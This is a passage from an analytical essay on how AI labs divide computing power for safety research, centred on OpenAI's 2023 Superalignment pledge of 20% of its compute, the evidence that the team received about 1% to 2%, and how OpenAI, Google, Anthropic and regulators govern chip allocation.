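Monitoring is different because the compute it needs grows with use. The imaginary lab from the first section had 40,000 chips available for customers and 3,000 for safety work. At OpenAI's overhead of roughly 20%, monitoring all of the imaginary lab's customer traffic would take about 8,000 chips, more than twice its safety allocation.

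Some safety work has to be done at the scale of the newest model. After the July hack, OpenAI had to find out whether its new safeguards worked during reinforcement learning on Astra-class models. From July 20 to August 6, runs to test safety and security improvements used most of the chips in those experiments. OpenAI doesn't say how many chips they used, but these runs used much more computing power than reading transcripts or studying a small model.

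So a cut in safety compute would affect some safety work much more than other work. On Gan's assumptions, halving safety compute would slow a lab's learning about safety by 15%, about half the loss in the standard case for research in general. With that average loss, a theorist could notice no difference while an evaluation team had to abandon its longest tests.

### Chips, staff, time and access

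Safety teams have run short of different things at different times. OpenAI's superintelligence team complained of a shortage of compute in 2024. Altman and Anthropic have emphasized safety researchers' need for access to the newest models, although OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit from building those models.

In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers had plenty of chips but limited access to the Astra model. On August 7 the company required anyone running Astra to use more secure systems, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that total use fell by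 only about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that researchers will find other uses for chips when a new control blocks one kind of work. That is probably true of a team that can test a general idea about reinforcement learning on an older model. But a safety team that needs to know whether Astra is dangerous can't find out by testing Astra's predecessor. More chips in August would have done little to help that team until it had a secure place to use them.

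Before a launch, time may be scarcer than either. Running the 10,000 agent tasks in the table would take more than two days with 100 chips, or less than six hours with 1,000 chips if the lab could run them all at once. But one person spending ten minutes on each result would need about 42 working weeks to read them all. The team could hire more readers, read a sample or have AI do a first pass. Using AI would save staff time but require more chips, and the team would have to trust one model to detect another's faults.

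## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for superintelligence safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised the work 20% of the compute it had secured by then. By May 2024 both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI had dissolved the team, and people who knew its work were saying it had never received close to 20%. OpenAI told US senators that summer that it was still keeping the promise. The two sides disagree about both how much compute the team got and what OpenAI had promised.

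### The wording

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, gave themselves four years to solve the problem of superintelligence safety. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on "vast amounts of compute." They also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods would catch the worst cases, which would also take a lot of chips.

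OpenAI stated the promise twice in its announcement, in slightly different words. In the first paragraph, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort," which most readers would take to mean the team's effort. Further down, it said the 20% would go "to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment." It called the new team its main research bet there, but said it expected many other teams to contribute. Under the second wording, OpenAI could have given some of the compute, perhaps even most of it, to people outside the team.

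OpenAI could not so easily have counted all its safety work toward the 20%. Leike and Sutskever described the new team's work as an addition to the company's existing work to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, disinformation and bias. The most natural reading is that the 20% was for superintelligence alignment, whichever team did it, and that safety work on current products would use compute beyond that.

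Many people dropped the cutoff date when they repeated the promise. The South China Morning Post ran a headline in which the mission would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described in its newsletter a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute." Leike also left out the date when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The cutoff date mattered a great deal because OpenAI's compute was about to grow very fast.

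### Refused requests

Leike resigned in May 2024, a couple of days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point," as Fortune (2024) reported. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He also wrote that over the previous few months his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do crucial research. His account is the best public evidence about the shortage because he ran the team and spoke on the record, but he gave no figure.

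*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous sources who knew the safety team's work. All six said the team never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team, which had about 25 members at the end, received compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which was revised every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

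One of the six said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the same person said a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

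The sources told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back those shares if they criticized the company. The sources therefore had good reason to stay anonymous, but their anonymity prevents outsiders from judging how much each person knew. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

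Altman and Brockman answered Leike's posts by thanking him and describing an approach based on close testing of the models OpenAI was developing, with less weight on theories about how to make much stronger future models safe. If OpenAI had changed its mind in this way, it might reasonably have refused compute to a team working on superintelligence, but that would have changed the plan it had announced ten months before.

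An April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman and OpenAI reported that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. In passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it gave the 1% to 2% figure, and one researcher said most of the team's compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips." When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool."

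OpenAI reassigned the remaining members when it dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI were still at the company in August 2024. Some of them were doing similar work on other teams, so the research on superintelligence didn't stop. Kokotajlo had left in April and was a critic of the company, and his estimate doesn't show how much computing power the research received. More safety staff left in 2026, including several senior alignment researchers, according to The Next Web, citing Axios.

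### How the promise changed

Five US senators wrote to Altman on July 22, 2024, asking whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the real percentage was (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Their description of the commitment left out the cutoff date and superintelligence, which made it easier for OpenAI to say yes.

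Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the senators in a letter on July 31. He said OpenAI would keep its promise to put 20% of its computing resources toward safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reports. He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company, rather than for one team. Altman repeated this on X the next day, in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Neither gave the actual percentage the senators had asked about.

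| When | Who | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, first paragraph | OpenAI | compute secured to date | "this effort," just after the new team |
| July 2023, further down | OpenAI | compute secured to date, over four years | superintelligence alignment |
| July 22, 2024 | five senators | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research |
| July 31, 2024 | Kwon | computing resources OpenAI had secured, over several years | AI safety across the company |
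| August 1, 2024 | Altman | "the computing resources" | "safety efforts across the entire company" |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's safety standards page | "our compute" | superintelligence alignment |

The last row comes from *Superalignment Research Commitment* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies. On May 12, 2026, it captured a page on which OpenAI still described its Superalignment team and its commitment of 20% of its compute to the problem in the present tense, though the team had been gone for two years. This was more likely neglect than deceit, but a reader of that page would have thought OpenAI's promise was much larger than the one it made in 2023.

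The 2023 announcement supports Kwon and Altman's claim that the promise wasn't only for one team, since it mentions others. Extending the promise to all safety work is harder to reconcile with the announcement. It would also make the promise much easier to keep, since some ordinary product work would count toward it.

### The readings in numbers

In this example, the compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023 equals 100 units, and its total compute then triples every year, which is close to the growth OpenAI has reported for 2023 to 2025. The table shows the units that safety research would receive in each of the four years, with its share of the total in brackets.

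| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole compute, for comparison | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| A fifth of all compute, whenever secured | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
| A fifth of the 2023 compute, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| A fifth of one year's 2023 compute, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
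| The same amount, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |

The size of the promise depends on what "compute" means. If it means chips, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips should be used for superintelligence safety for all four years. That comes to 80 units of calculation, assuming all the 2023 chips together can do 100 units a year. If "compute" means an amount of calculation, such as everything those chips could do in one year, OpenAI can fulfill the promise by using 20 units in total.

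A fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts that OpenAI had in 2023 is 40 megawatts, which would cost $400 million to $600 million a year on Amodei's estimate of what a gigawatt costs. Four years of that would cost $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion, while a single year's worth spread over the four years would cost a quarter as much. The New Yorker valued the promise at potentially more than a billion dollars, which fits the 80-unit reading better. This comparison is rough because the cost estimate is more recent than the promise, and "secured" might have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the base larger.

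Because OpenAI's compute grows, every reading of the promise tied to 2023 commits it to only a small share of its total compute. Over the four years, 80 units is 2% of that total and 20 units is 0.5%. In the fourth year, OpenAI could supply the 20 units with less than three days' use of all its chips. Someone who took "20%" in 2023 to mean a fifth of OpenAI's compute over the whole period would have expected 800 units.

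### Whether 1% to 2% could be enough

The reported 1% to 2% is close to the 2.2% in the third year of the 80-unit reading only by coincidence, since the team lasted only about ten months. At a steady growth rate, OpenAI's total would have risen from 100 units to about 250 in that time, averaging about 164. The team's 1% to 2% would then be about 1.6 to 3.3 units.

That is at most a sixth of the 20 units it should have had if the promise meant a fifth of the 2023 chips every year. If the promise meant the smaller amount, spread evenly over time, it should have had 5 units, and it got between a third and two-thirds of that. OpenAI would be on schedule only if it had planned to leave most of the compute until the end.

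A plan to give the team more compute later would have made some sense, because Leike and Sutskever wanted to build an automated researcher first and then give it huge amounts of compute, so they would have needed the most near the end. But nobody seems to have told the team about such a plan, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team in the first year.

If OpenAI made its promise to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to the team, it could still keep it. The four years run until July 2027. If work on the problem had continued to get 1% to 2% of a total that tripled every year, it would have received between 40 and 80 units by then. Even that share, which the team's members complained about, would have satisfied the smaller readings of the promise and possibly the 80-unit one. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist described building an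 automated AI researcher and using it to work on alignment as part of the company's most urgent goal (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). This is close to the 2023 plan, but he didn't say how much compute it would get, and no outsider knows how much OpenAI has used for such work since the team ended.

The 1% to 2% figure is also ambiguous. It may be a share of chips or of the work they did, and of OpenAI's total at the start of the period or at the end. If it is a share of chips, and the team's old chips did half as much work as the company's average chip, the team's share of computing power was roughly 0.5% to 1%.

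The team may still have had a lot of compute in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, so 1% to 2% would be $68 million to $136 million a year, or around $3 million to $5 million for each of 25 people. The value would be lower if the team was given old chips. Such a budget would be large for a university group, but a team that wanted to train large misaligned models from scratch could use it up in a few runs.

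### How good the evidence is

| Claim | Who vouches for it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promised 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | OpenAI's announcement | agrees, but says it covers all safety work |
| The team struggled for compute | Leike, by name | thanked him and described its approach to safety |
| The team never came near 20%, and its extra requests failed | six unnamed people, in Kahn's article | didn't respond |
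| The team got 1% to 2% of the compute | four unnamed people, in the New Yorker | no public figure of its own |
| Most of the team's chips were the oldest | one unnamed researcher, in the New Yorker | no public figure of its own |
| The better chips went to profit-making work | the researchers' belief, in the New Yorker | disputes it |
| OpenAI has kept the promise | Kwon and Altman, in 2024 | its own claim, without figures |

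The unnamed sources agree with each other and with Leike, and the two articles were published two years apart. However, some of the same people may have spoken to both, so there may be fewer than ten separate sources. The team probably got far less than 20% of the 2023 compute. The 1% to 2% figure is plausible but less certain.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders, went to trial in 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different OpenAI safety team, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products, Piedmont Exedra reports. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI needed a great deal of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Her reported testimony doesn't include a figure for the Superalignment team's computing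 power. She also recalled hearing at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband that team, but Kahn had reported about seven months earlier that it already had. His article is more reliable on the date because he wrote it at the time.

Musk's lawyer tried to bring up the New Yorker's article while questioning Altman, but the judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about OpenAI's mission and structure, so the verdict doesn't show whether the company kept its promise on compute.

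### Who got the chips instead

OpenAI could have supplied the promised compute from its research budget without turning away customers. Epoch AI estimates that about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to research. In the second year of the table, a fifth of the 2023 compute is 6.7% of the total, or about 9% of a research budget of that size. Leike's remark about shiny products suggests that serving customers took priority, and the team's researchers thought the same. Customer demand was certainly high, and OpenAI paused ChatGPT Plus sales only four months after the promise.

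So the team was probably losing compute mostly to other researchers. McGrew, who passed on the refusals, ran research and would have weighed the team's requests against those of his other teams. Pachocki writes that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident it could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He also says that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. Those results came in the same summer as the promise and would have given the head of research an obvious use for spare chips. No source says that the reasoning work took the team's share, so this is a guess from the timing. Reasoning models later gave OpenAI one of its main safety tools, since staff can monitor the written steps, so the company could argue that chips used for the reasoning work also served safety.

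Internal conflict made the shortage worse. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them thought the shortage got worse after that month, but one said it had been there from the beginning. They can both be right. If Murati did say that the commitment had never been realistic, the sixth source is right about the main cause, and the team lost what protection it had when it lost Sutskever. OpenAI also paused Plus sales that November, so the timing alone can't show whether the boardroom fight or the rush of customers made the shortage worse.

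OpenAI doesn't seem to have set aside the promised compute in its quarterly budget. The safety team had to request compute like every other team, which a reserved share should make unnecessary.

### A promise that outsiders could check

ConductAtlas notes that OpenAI's page doesn't define how to measure the compute, over what period, or who would verify it. A better promise would settle at least six things:

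| Term | What OpenAI left open in 2023 | Wording that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | how much compute it had secured, and whether orders counted | a stated amount, or all compute the company uses in the period |
| Unit | chips, chip-hours, operations or money | operations the chips can perform, at a stated precision |
| Period | every year, once over four years, or mostly at the end | a minimum for each quarter |
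| Chip quality | whether the oldest chips counted in full | the same mix of chips and networks that other research teams get |
| Eligible work | one team, one problem or all safety | named kinds of research, with named exclusions |
| Auditor | nobody | an outside body with access to the records of chip use |

A company that states clearly which compute its percentage applies to might end up promising a smaller percentage. If its compute triples every year, 2% of each year's compute provides as much over four years as 20% of the first year's compute supplied annually. Starting from 100 units in the first year, both total 80 units, but the 2% pledge delivers 54 of them in the final year. A safety team that needed chips early would prefer the fixed amount, and one worried about keeping up with ever larger models would prefer the percentage. A 2% pledge would have drawn less attention in 2023,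 but everyone would have known what to expect in 2027.

The hardest part of writing a compute promise is defining which work counts. Someone could easily confuse OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring its newest models with its 2023 promise. The Next Web points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its compute it monitors. If a company with 100 units of compute uses 50 for monitored inference and another 10 for the monitoring, counting the monitoring would fill half of a 20% promise without any research. A promise about research should therefore exclude routine monitoring or give it a separate allowance. Pachocki thinks progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI generally, so people could still dispute whether some projects count, whatever the list of eligible work.

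Measuring the rest looks feasible. OpenAI published how far the number of chips assigned to its Astra-class experiments fell in one week of August 2026, so it evidently keeps records detailed enough for a quarterly count. Pachocki has also suggested that outside auditors could enforce safety standards for AI development. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Those assessments don't cover compute budgets, but the assessors could check them if OpenAI agreed. They would need to see the requests that managers refused as well as the records of chip use, because chip use alone can't distinguish a team that has enough chips from one that has given up asking for more.

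## Who decides, and who can check

An auditor who wanted to know why a safety team was short of chips would first have to find out who turned down its requests. Outsiders can't name that person at most labs, though they can name several of the people who divide the chips at OpenAI. One of those people has since left, and others have taken over her duties.

### OpenAI's three levels

In autumn 2025 Greg Brockman described three levels of decisions. Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, the head of the applications business, set the split between research and products. The research leaders divided their share among projects, and a small team moved chips from projects that were ending to ones that were starting.

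On this account, the research leaders don't decide how much computing power research gets. When they turn down a researcher's request, the reason may be that two other people met and assigned that computing power to ChatGPT.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the middle level in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. In 2024, OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune (2024), so it now decides on projects more often. Spending ten minutes on each project would take 50 hours, so Chen and Pachocki must rely a good deal on what they already think of the people involved.

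Chen said researchers are "very creative" about making backroom deals for GPUs, and that the hardest part is telling a team that OpenAI can't fund its project for now. He also said exploratory research gets more compute than training the final model. He gave no figure, but this fits Epoch AI's estimate for 2024.

By June 2026 OpenAI had changed the method somewhat, and Chen described allocation as "a little bit more directive" in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). The leaders give large blocks of compute to three to five big bets from each research group, and each manager also gets a flexible pool to use for other ideas. He named three main areas: pretraining, reinforcement learning, and alignment together with post-training. If each has three to five bets, the total is between nine and 15, and most of the 300 projects presumably depend on the managers' pools.

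Alignment shares an area with post-training, which makes a model useful to customers. An alignment project may therefore compete with work that has a launch date for one of a few large blocks of compute. A manager could use the flexible pool to protect an alignment project that the leaders ranked low, or to improve the product. Chen didn't say how the area divides its compute.

The top level has changed more. Simo went on medical leave in April 2026, and Brockman oversaw products in her absence. In May OpenAI made him head of product strategy in addition to his work on infrastructure, according to a Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). Simo stepped down in July, and OpenAI didn't plan to replace her, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Brockman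 also gained control of nearly all commercial operations and answers only to Altman, according to Parekh's summary of The Verge's reporting.

Brockman has probably taken over Simo's part in dividing computing power, but OpenAI hasn't said so. Simo's memo to staff split her duties among Brockman, the finance chief Sarah Friar and the strategy chief Jason Kwon, so Friar may have a say too. If Brockman did take over, the executive who led OpenAI's work on infrastructure now also represents the products that need the chips. That should make decisions faster, but it also removes a disagreement between two executives that might have helped research.

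It is hard to guess which side he would take. He regretted taking chips from researchers for the image generator, but he now has to deliver revenue before a planned stock market listing. He told reporters in July that he had focused on compute and models the year before and had since turned to the "compute-powered economy," according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

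OpenAI's safety research lost senior people during the same summer. Axios lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. It also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization. The Superalignment team had found it harder to win arguments over compute without Ilya Sutskever, and these departures could have a similar effect. There is no public evidence that they have, and in August OpenAI said it was moving compute toward safety.

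### Google's order of priority

In October 2026, Sundar Pichai said on a podcast that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on Google's compute, even though this can limit what Google Cloud sells in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*. *算力告急*, by 许, reports that he had also told investors in the spring that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. Google Cloud's revenue still grew by 82% in the second quarter, to $24.8 billion, so this priority has not yet hurt Google much.

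Pichai said Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead. Much of the capacity available in 2027 therefore depends on what executives ordered in 2024 and 2025, and on what the cloud business has promised customers since then. Having first claim on chips matters most when Google hasn't already sold them.

Pichai's order ranks DeepMind above the cloud business, but it doesn't show how DeepMind divides its own chips. Anna Goldie, who left to co-found a startup, told Bloomberg, in the article The Star reprinted, that she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission." She may have been exaggerating, but even if ten managers in a row each approve 90% of the requests they receive, only about 35% of requests get through.

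High rank didn't guarantee compute either. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher who had left to start a company. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut its compute in favor of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterward. The $2.7 billion would rent 10,000 GPUs for more than two and a half years at the roughly $11.50 per GPU-hour that Google pays SpaceX.

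It isn't certain that the cut made Shazeer leave. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quotes his public statement, in which he called leaving a difficult decision, praised his colleagues and didn't mention compute. People rarely criticize an employer in such statements, so his silence is weak evidence either way. He co-led Gemini, so the case shows that even work under one of Google's most senior researchers could lose chips. The opening of the article doesn't identify the other project or who decided on the cut, so customers may have had nothing to do with it.

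### The other labs

Much less is public about the other companies:

| Company | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It plans compute as a single pool and keeps a minimum for model development | How high the minimum is, and who rules on safety teams' requests |
| Microsoft | New GPUs went to its own products first, then research, then Azure customers, in late 2025 | How it divides the research part |
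| Meta | It had no cloud customers to supply as of June 2026 | The split between feeds, advertising and AI research |
| SpaceX/xAI | Elon Musk speaks for the company on who rents its chips | Any regular procedure for dividing the rest |

Anthropic has a chief compute officer, Tom Brown, but it isn't public whether he would settle a dispute between a safety team and a team training the next Claude. None of the four companies has published a rule that puts safety research ahead of other research when chips run short.

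### A market for chips

Google Brain, the research lab that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, let researchers decide for themselves. Each received credits to spend on chips, at a price that rose and fell with demand, according to Goldie and her former colleague Andrew Dai. Some pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation.

Suppose each researcher gets 100 credits a week, and an hour on one chip costs 2 credits in the afternoon but half a credit overnight. One researcher can buy 50 chip-hours in the afternoon or 200 overnight. Ten who pool their credits can buy 2,000 chip-hours overnight, enough to run 250 chips for eight hours. The lower night price encourages researchers to work when chips would otherwise be idle, and nobody has to persuade a manager that an odd idea is worth trying.

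Such a market can't easily assemble the chips for a frontier model. A 90-day training run on 100,000 chips takes 216 million chip-hours. Even at the night price, that would use up the weekly credits of more than a million researchers. A lab has to take those chips out of the market before the run starts, which makes the remaining chips more expensive for everyone else.

The price also reflects how much researchers want the chips, which may differ from what the work is worth to the company or the public. A lab could correct for this by giving some people more credits. If 30 of its 500 researchers work on safety and everyone gets the same allowance, safety has 6% of the credits. Doubling the allowance for those 30 raises that to about 11%. This simple change would reserve a share for safety and let the safety researchers choose their own projects. But the pool of computing power shrinks whenever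 the lab starts a big run, so they would also need a guaranteed amount.

### Executives, rankings and requests

Executives can commit a large block of chips to an idea that most of their staff doubt. Chen's example is reasoning, which he told both podcasts was an unpopular bet. OpenAI already had a method that worked, and people asked why it should pursue another one. He says Pachocki and Sutskever had the conviction to start. In a market like Google Brain's, the idea might never have attracted enough credits.

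The weakness is that a project depends on the support of one person, who can change their mind or leave, as Sutskever did. Executives also spend time on disputes that a rule could settle. Clark and colleagues describe executives at AI companies having to intervene personally in the competition for compute.

A ranked list makes the priorities visible to everyone, including people who disagree with them. Chen says other work can exist, but it has to be "clearly number two." This approach favors projects with an obvious place in the main plan. A project just below the cutoff gets no chips, even though it may be nearly as good as the one above it. A ranking also compares projects one by one, while some safety work is valuable only because of another project. A test for deception in a new model has little use if the model is never trained but becomes very useful if the model is about to go on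 sale. It would make more sense to approve the test together with the training run.

When managers judge each request as it comes, they can respond to a surprising result the same week, but they also reward people who ask often and exaggerate. Suppose researchers request twice as many chips as the lab has, and a manager grants everyone half. Researchers soon learn to ask for double. Someone who needs 4,000 chips for an experiment and asks for 4,000 gets 2,000 and can't run it, while a colleague who needs 2,000 and asks for 4,000 gets enough. OpenAI's managers can partly avoid this because they know their researchers, but that is harder when a request passes through several layers of management.

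OpenAI now combines these methods. Its leaders choose the biggest projects, managers judge smaller requests, and a small team handles daily changes. This seems sensible because no single method suits both a run on 100,000 GPUs and an afternoon's test on eight. But a safety team can be denied computing power at any level, and people at one level may mistake a refusal at another for a shortage.

### Chips as a reason to stay

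Labs also use compute to recruit and keep people. Google offered Goldie more compute to stay, and Jan Leike called OpenAI's 20% promise an effective retention tool. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's new superintelligence lab would have by far the most compute per researcher.

A lab that hands out chips this way gives them to the people with the best offers elsewhere, who may not have the best experiments. It has to take the chips from someone else, who may then look for another job. The lab's offer can also fail, as it did with Goldie, though Google kept the chips.

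Safety researchers may have less bargaining power than people who build better models, who can threaten to join a rival or raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of a safety researcher's alternatives are nonprofits and universities with far fewer chips, so leaving over a lack of compute would often mean having even less. Safety researchers still have some leverage because their public resignations hurt a lab's reputation. Leike's posts led senators to ask questions within about two months, but did not lead to a published figure.

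### Suppliers, customers and investors

Companies that rent out data centers influence how many chips a lab has and when they arrive, but they don't usually choose which researchers get to use them. At Anthropic, their influence comes through contracts rather than votes. Strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A partner that delivers capacity late can still force Anthropic to choose between customers and research.

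Large customers have less power than their spending suggests. Google's cap on Meta's use of Gemini was reportedly still in force in late June 2026, more than three months after it began, and other business customers also faced limits. Meta responded by moving work to its own new model, Muse Spark. Heavy use by companies like Meta did push Google to look for outside compute, including from SpaceX. Customers can get a lab to buy more chips, or they can leave, but they can't readily make it take chips from research. A customer who has paid for reserved capacity has a stronger claim.

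Investors can have reason to want computing power spent on customers or on research. Customers bring in money now, and Parekh sees OpenAI turning from a research lab into an operating company "pointed at revenue" ahead of its listing. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails. An investor who believes that should want plenty of research compute. Investors have less reason to want safety research that mostly benefits outsiders, unless they expect an accident to cost the company more than the chips do.

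### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic's unusual structure could give safety more weight. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The purpose in its charter is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. When it set up the trust, Anthropic planned for the trustees to elect one of five directors at first and three eventually. It also arranged for them to receive advance notice of certain actions that might materially affect the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

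The founders will also have great power. Their company will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The other voting shareholders, including people who buy shares in the listing, can't outvote the founders on those matters, even together. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

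| Who | Power over Anthropic | What it could mean for compute |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | elects a majority of directors | directors who insist on a safety share |
| The founders | 50.1% of general votes | can block other shareholders who want research cut |
| Employees, through Class E shares | votes on limited matters | with the founders, can overrule the trust |
| Public shareholders | one vote per Class A share | can object or sell |
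| Strategic partners | usually no votes | influence through contracts |

None of these powers includes deciding which team gets chips next week. A board could require management to reserve a share of computing power for safety, ask for a quarterly report on it, and replace a chief executive who ignored the requirement. Nobody has reported that Anthropic's board has done any of this. The trustees might get advance notice of a very large compute contract, but probably not of a launch that takes 5,000 chips from researchers.

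OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee that can stop the company from releasing a model. This affects compute indirectly, because managers who expect the committee to ask for more tests have a reason to set aside chips for them. They have less reason to do so for research that won't be ready before the next launch. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders control most of the shareholders' votes, so outside investors have little direct power over how executives divide the chips.

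### What the rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule on computing power for safety work. Companies that sign it agree that their management will oversee whether the people responsible for managing severe risks have adequate resources, including computing power. The code sets no minimum share, and companies don't have to publish how much they provide. A lab could also decide that a small number of old chips is adequate.

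California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to disclose how much compute they use for safety. The labs' own frameworks mostly tie precautions to what a model can do, so a lab could follow its framework while the share of its compute used for safety fell. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't reserve any compute for safety either.

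Independent ratings give labs slightly more reason to disclose. In 2025, one of the 100 points in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index was for showing how a developer divides compute among the teams that build a model. A developer could earn that point by disclosing the split, however little compute went to safety. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index graded companies on areas such as risk assessment and governance, but had no separate grade for safety compute.

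Dario Amodei's proposal of November 2026 would affect research use more directly, by making a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. If a lab made one such model a year, its capabilities researchers would work without the newest model's help for 16% to 25% of the year, or 33% to 49% if it made two.

They would keep all their chips during the wait and could run experiments as before, with agents based on the older model. If the new model was already on sale, the lab might serve customers with the chips that its research agents would have used. It could also give those chips to safety teams, who would have two or three months to study the model before it took part in research. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, and a block could free many more chips, as OpenAI's pauses did.

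Someone would have to decide which work helps to build the next model. A safety researcher might ask the new model to find mistakes in the training data, and the corrections would improve its successor. Forbidding that would delay some safety work, but allowing it would let a lab describe a good deal of capabilities work as safety work. Evaluators inside the lab, whom Amodei also wants, could check the records of who used the model and for what. They would have an easier job than auditors measuring a safety share, because the lab would have to keep the model away from most of its researchers entirely. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept such evaluators on its own but to slow down only if the whole industry does.

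### What anyone can verify now

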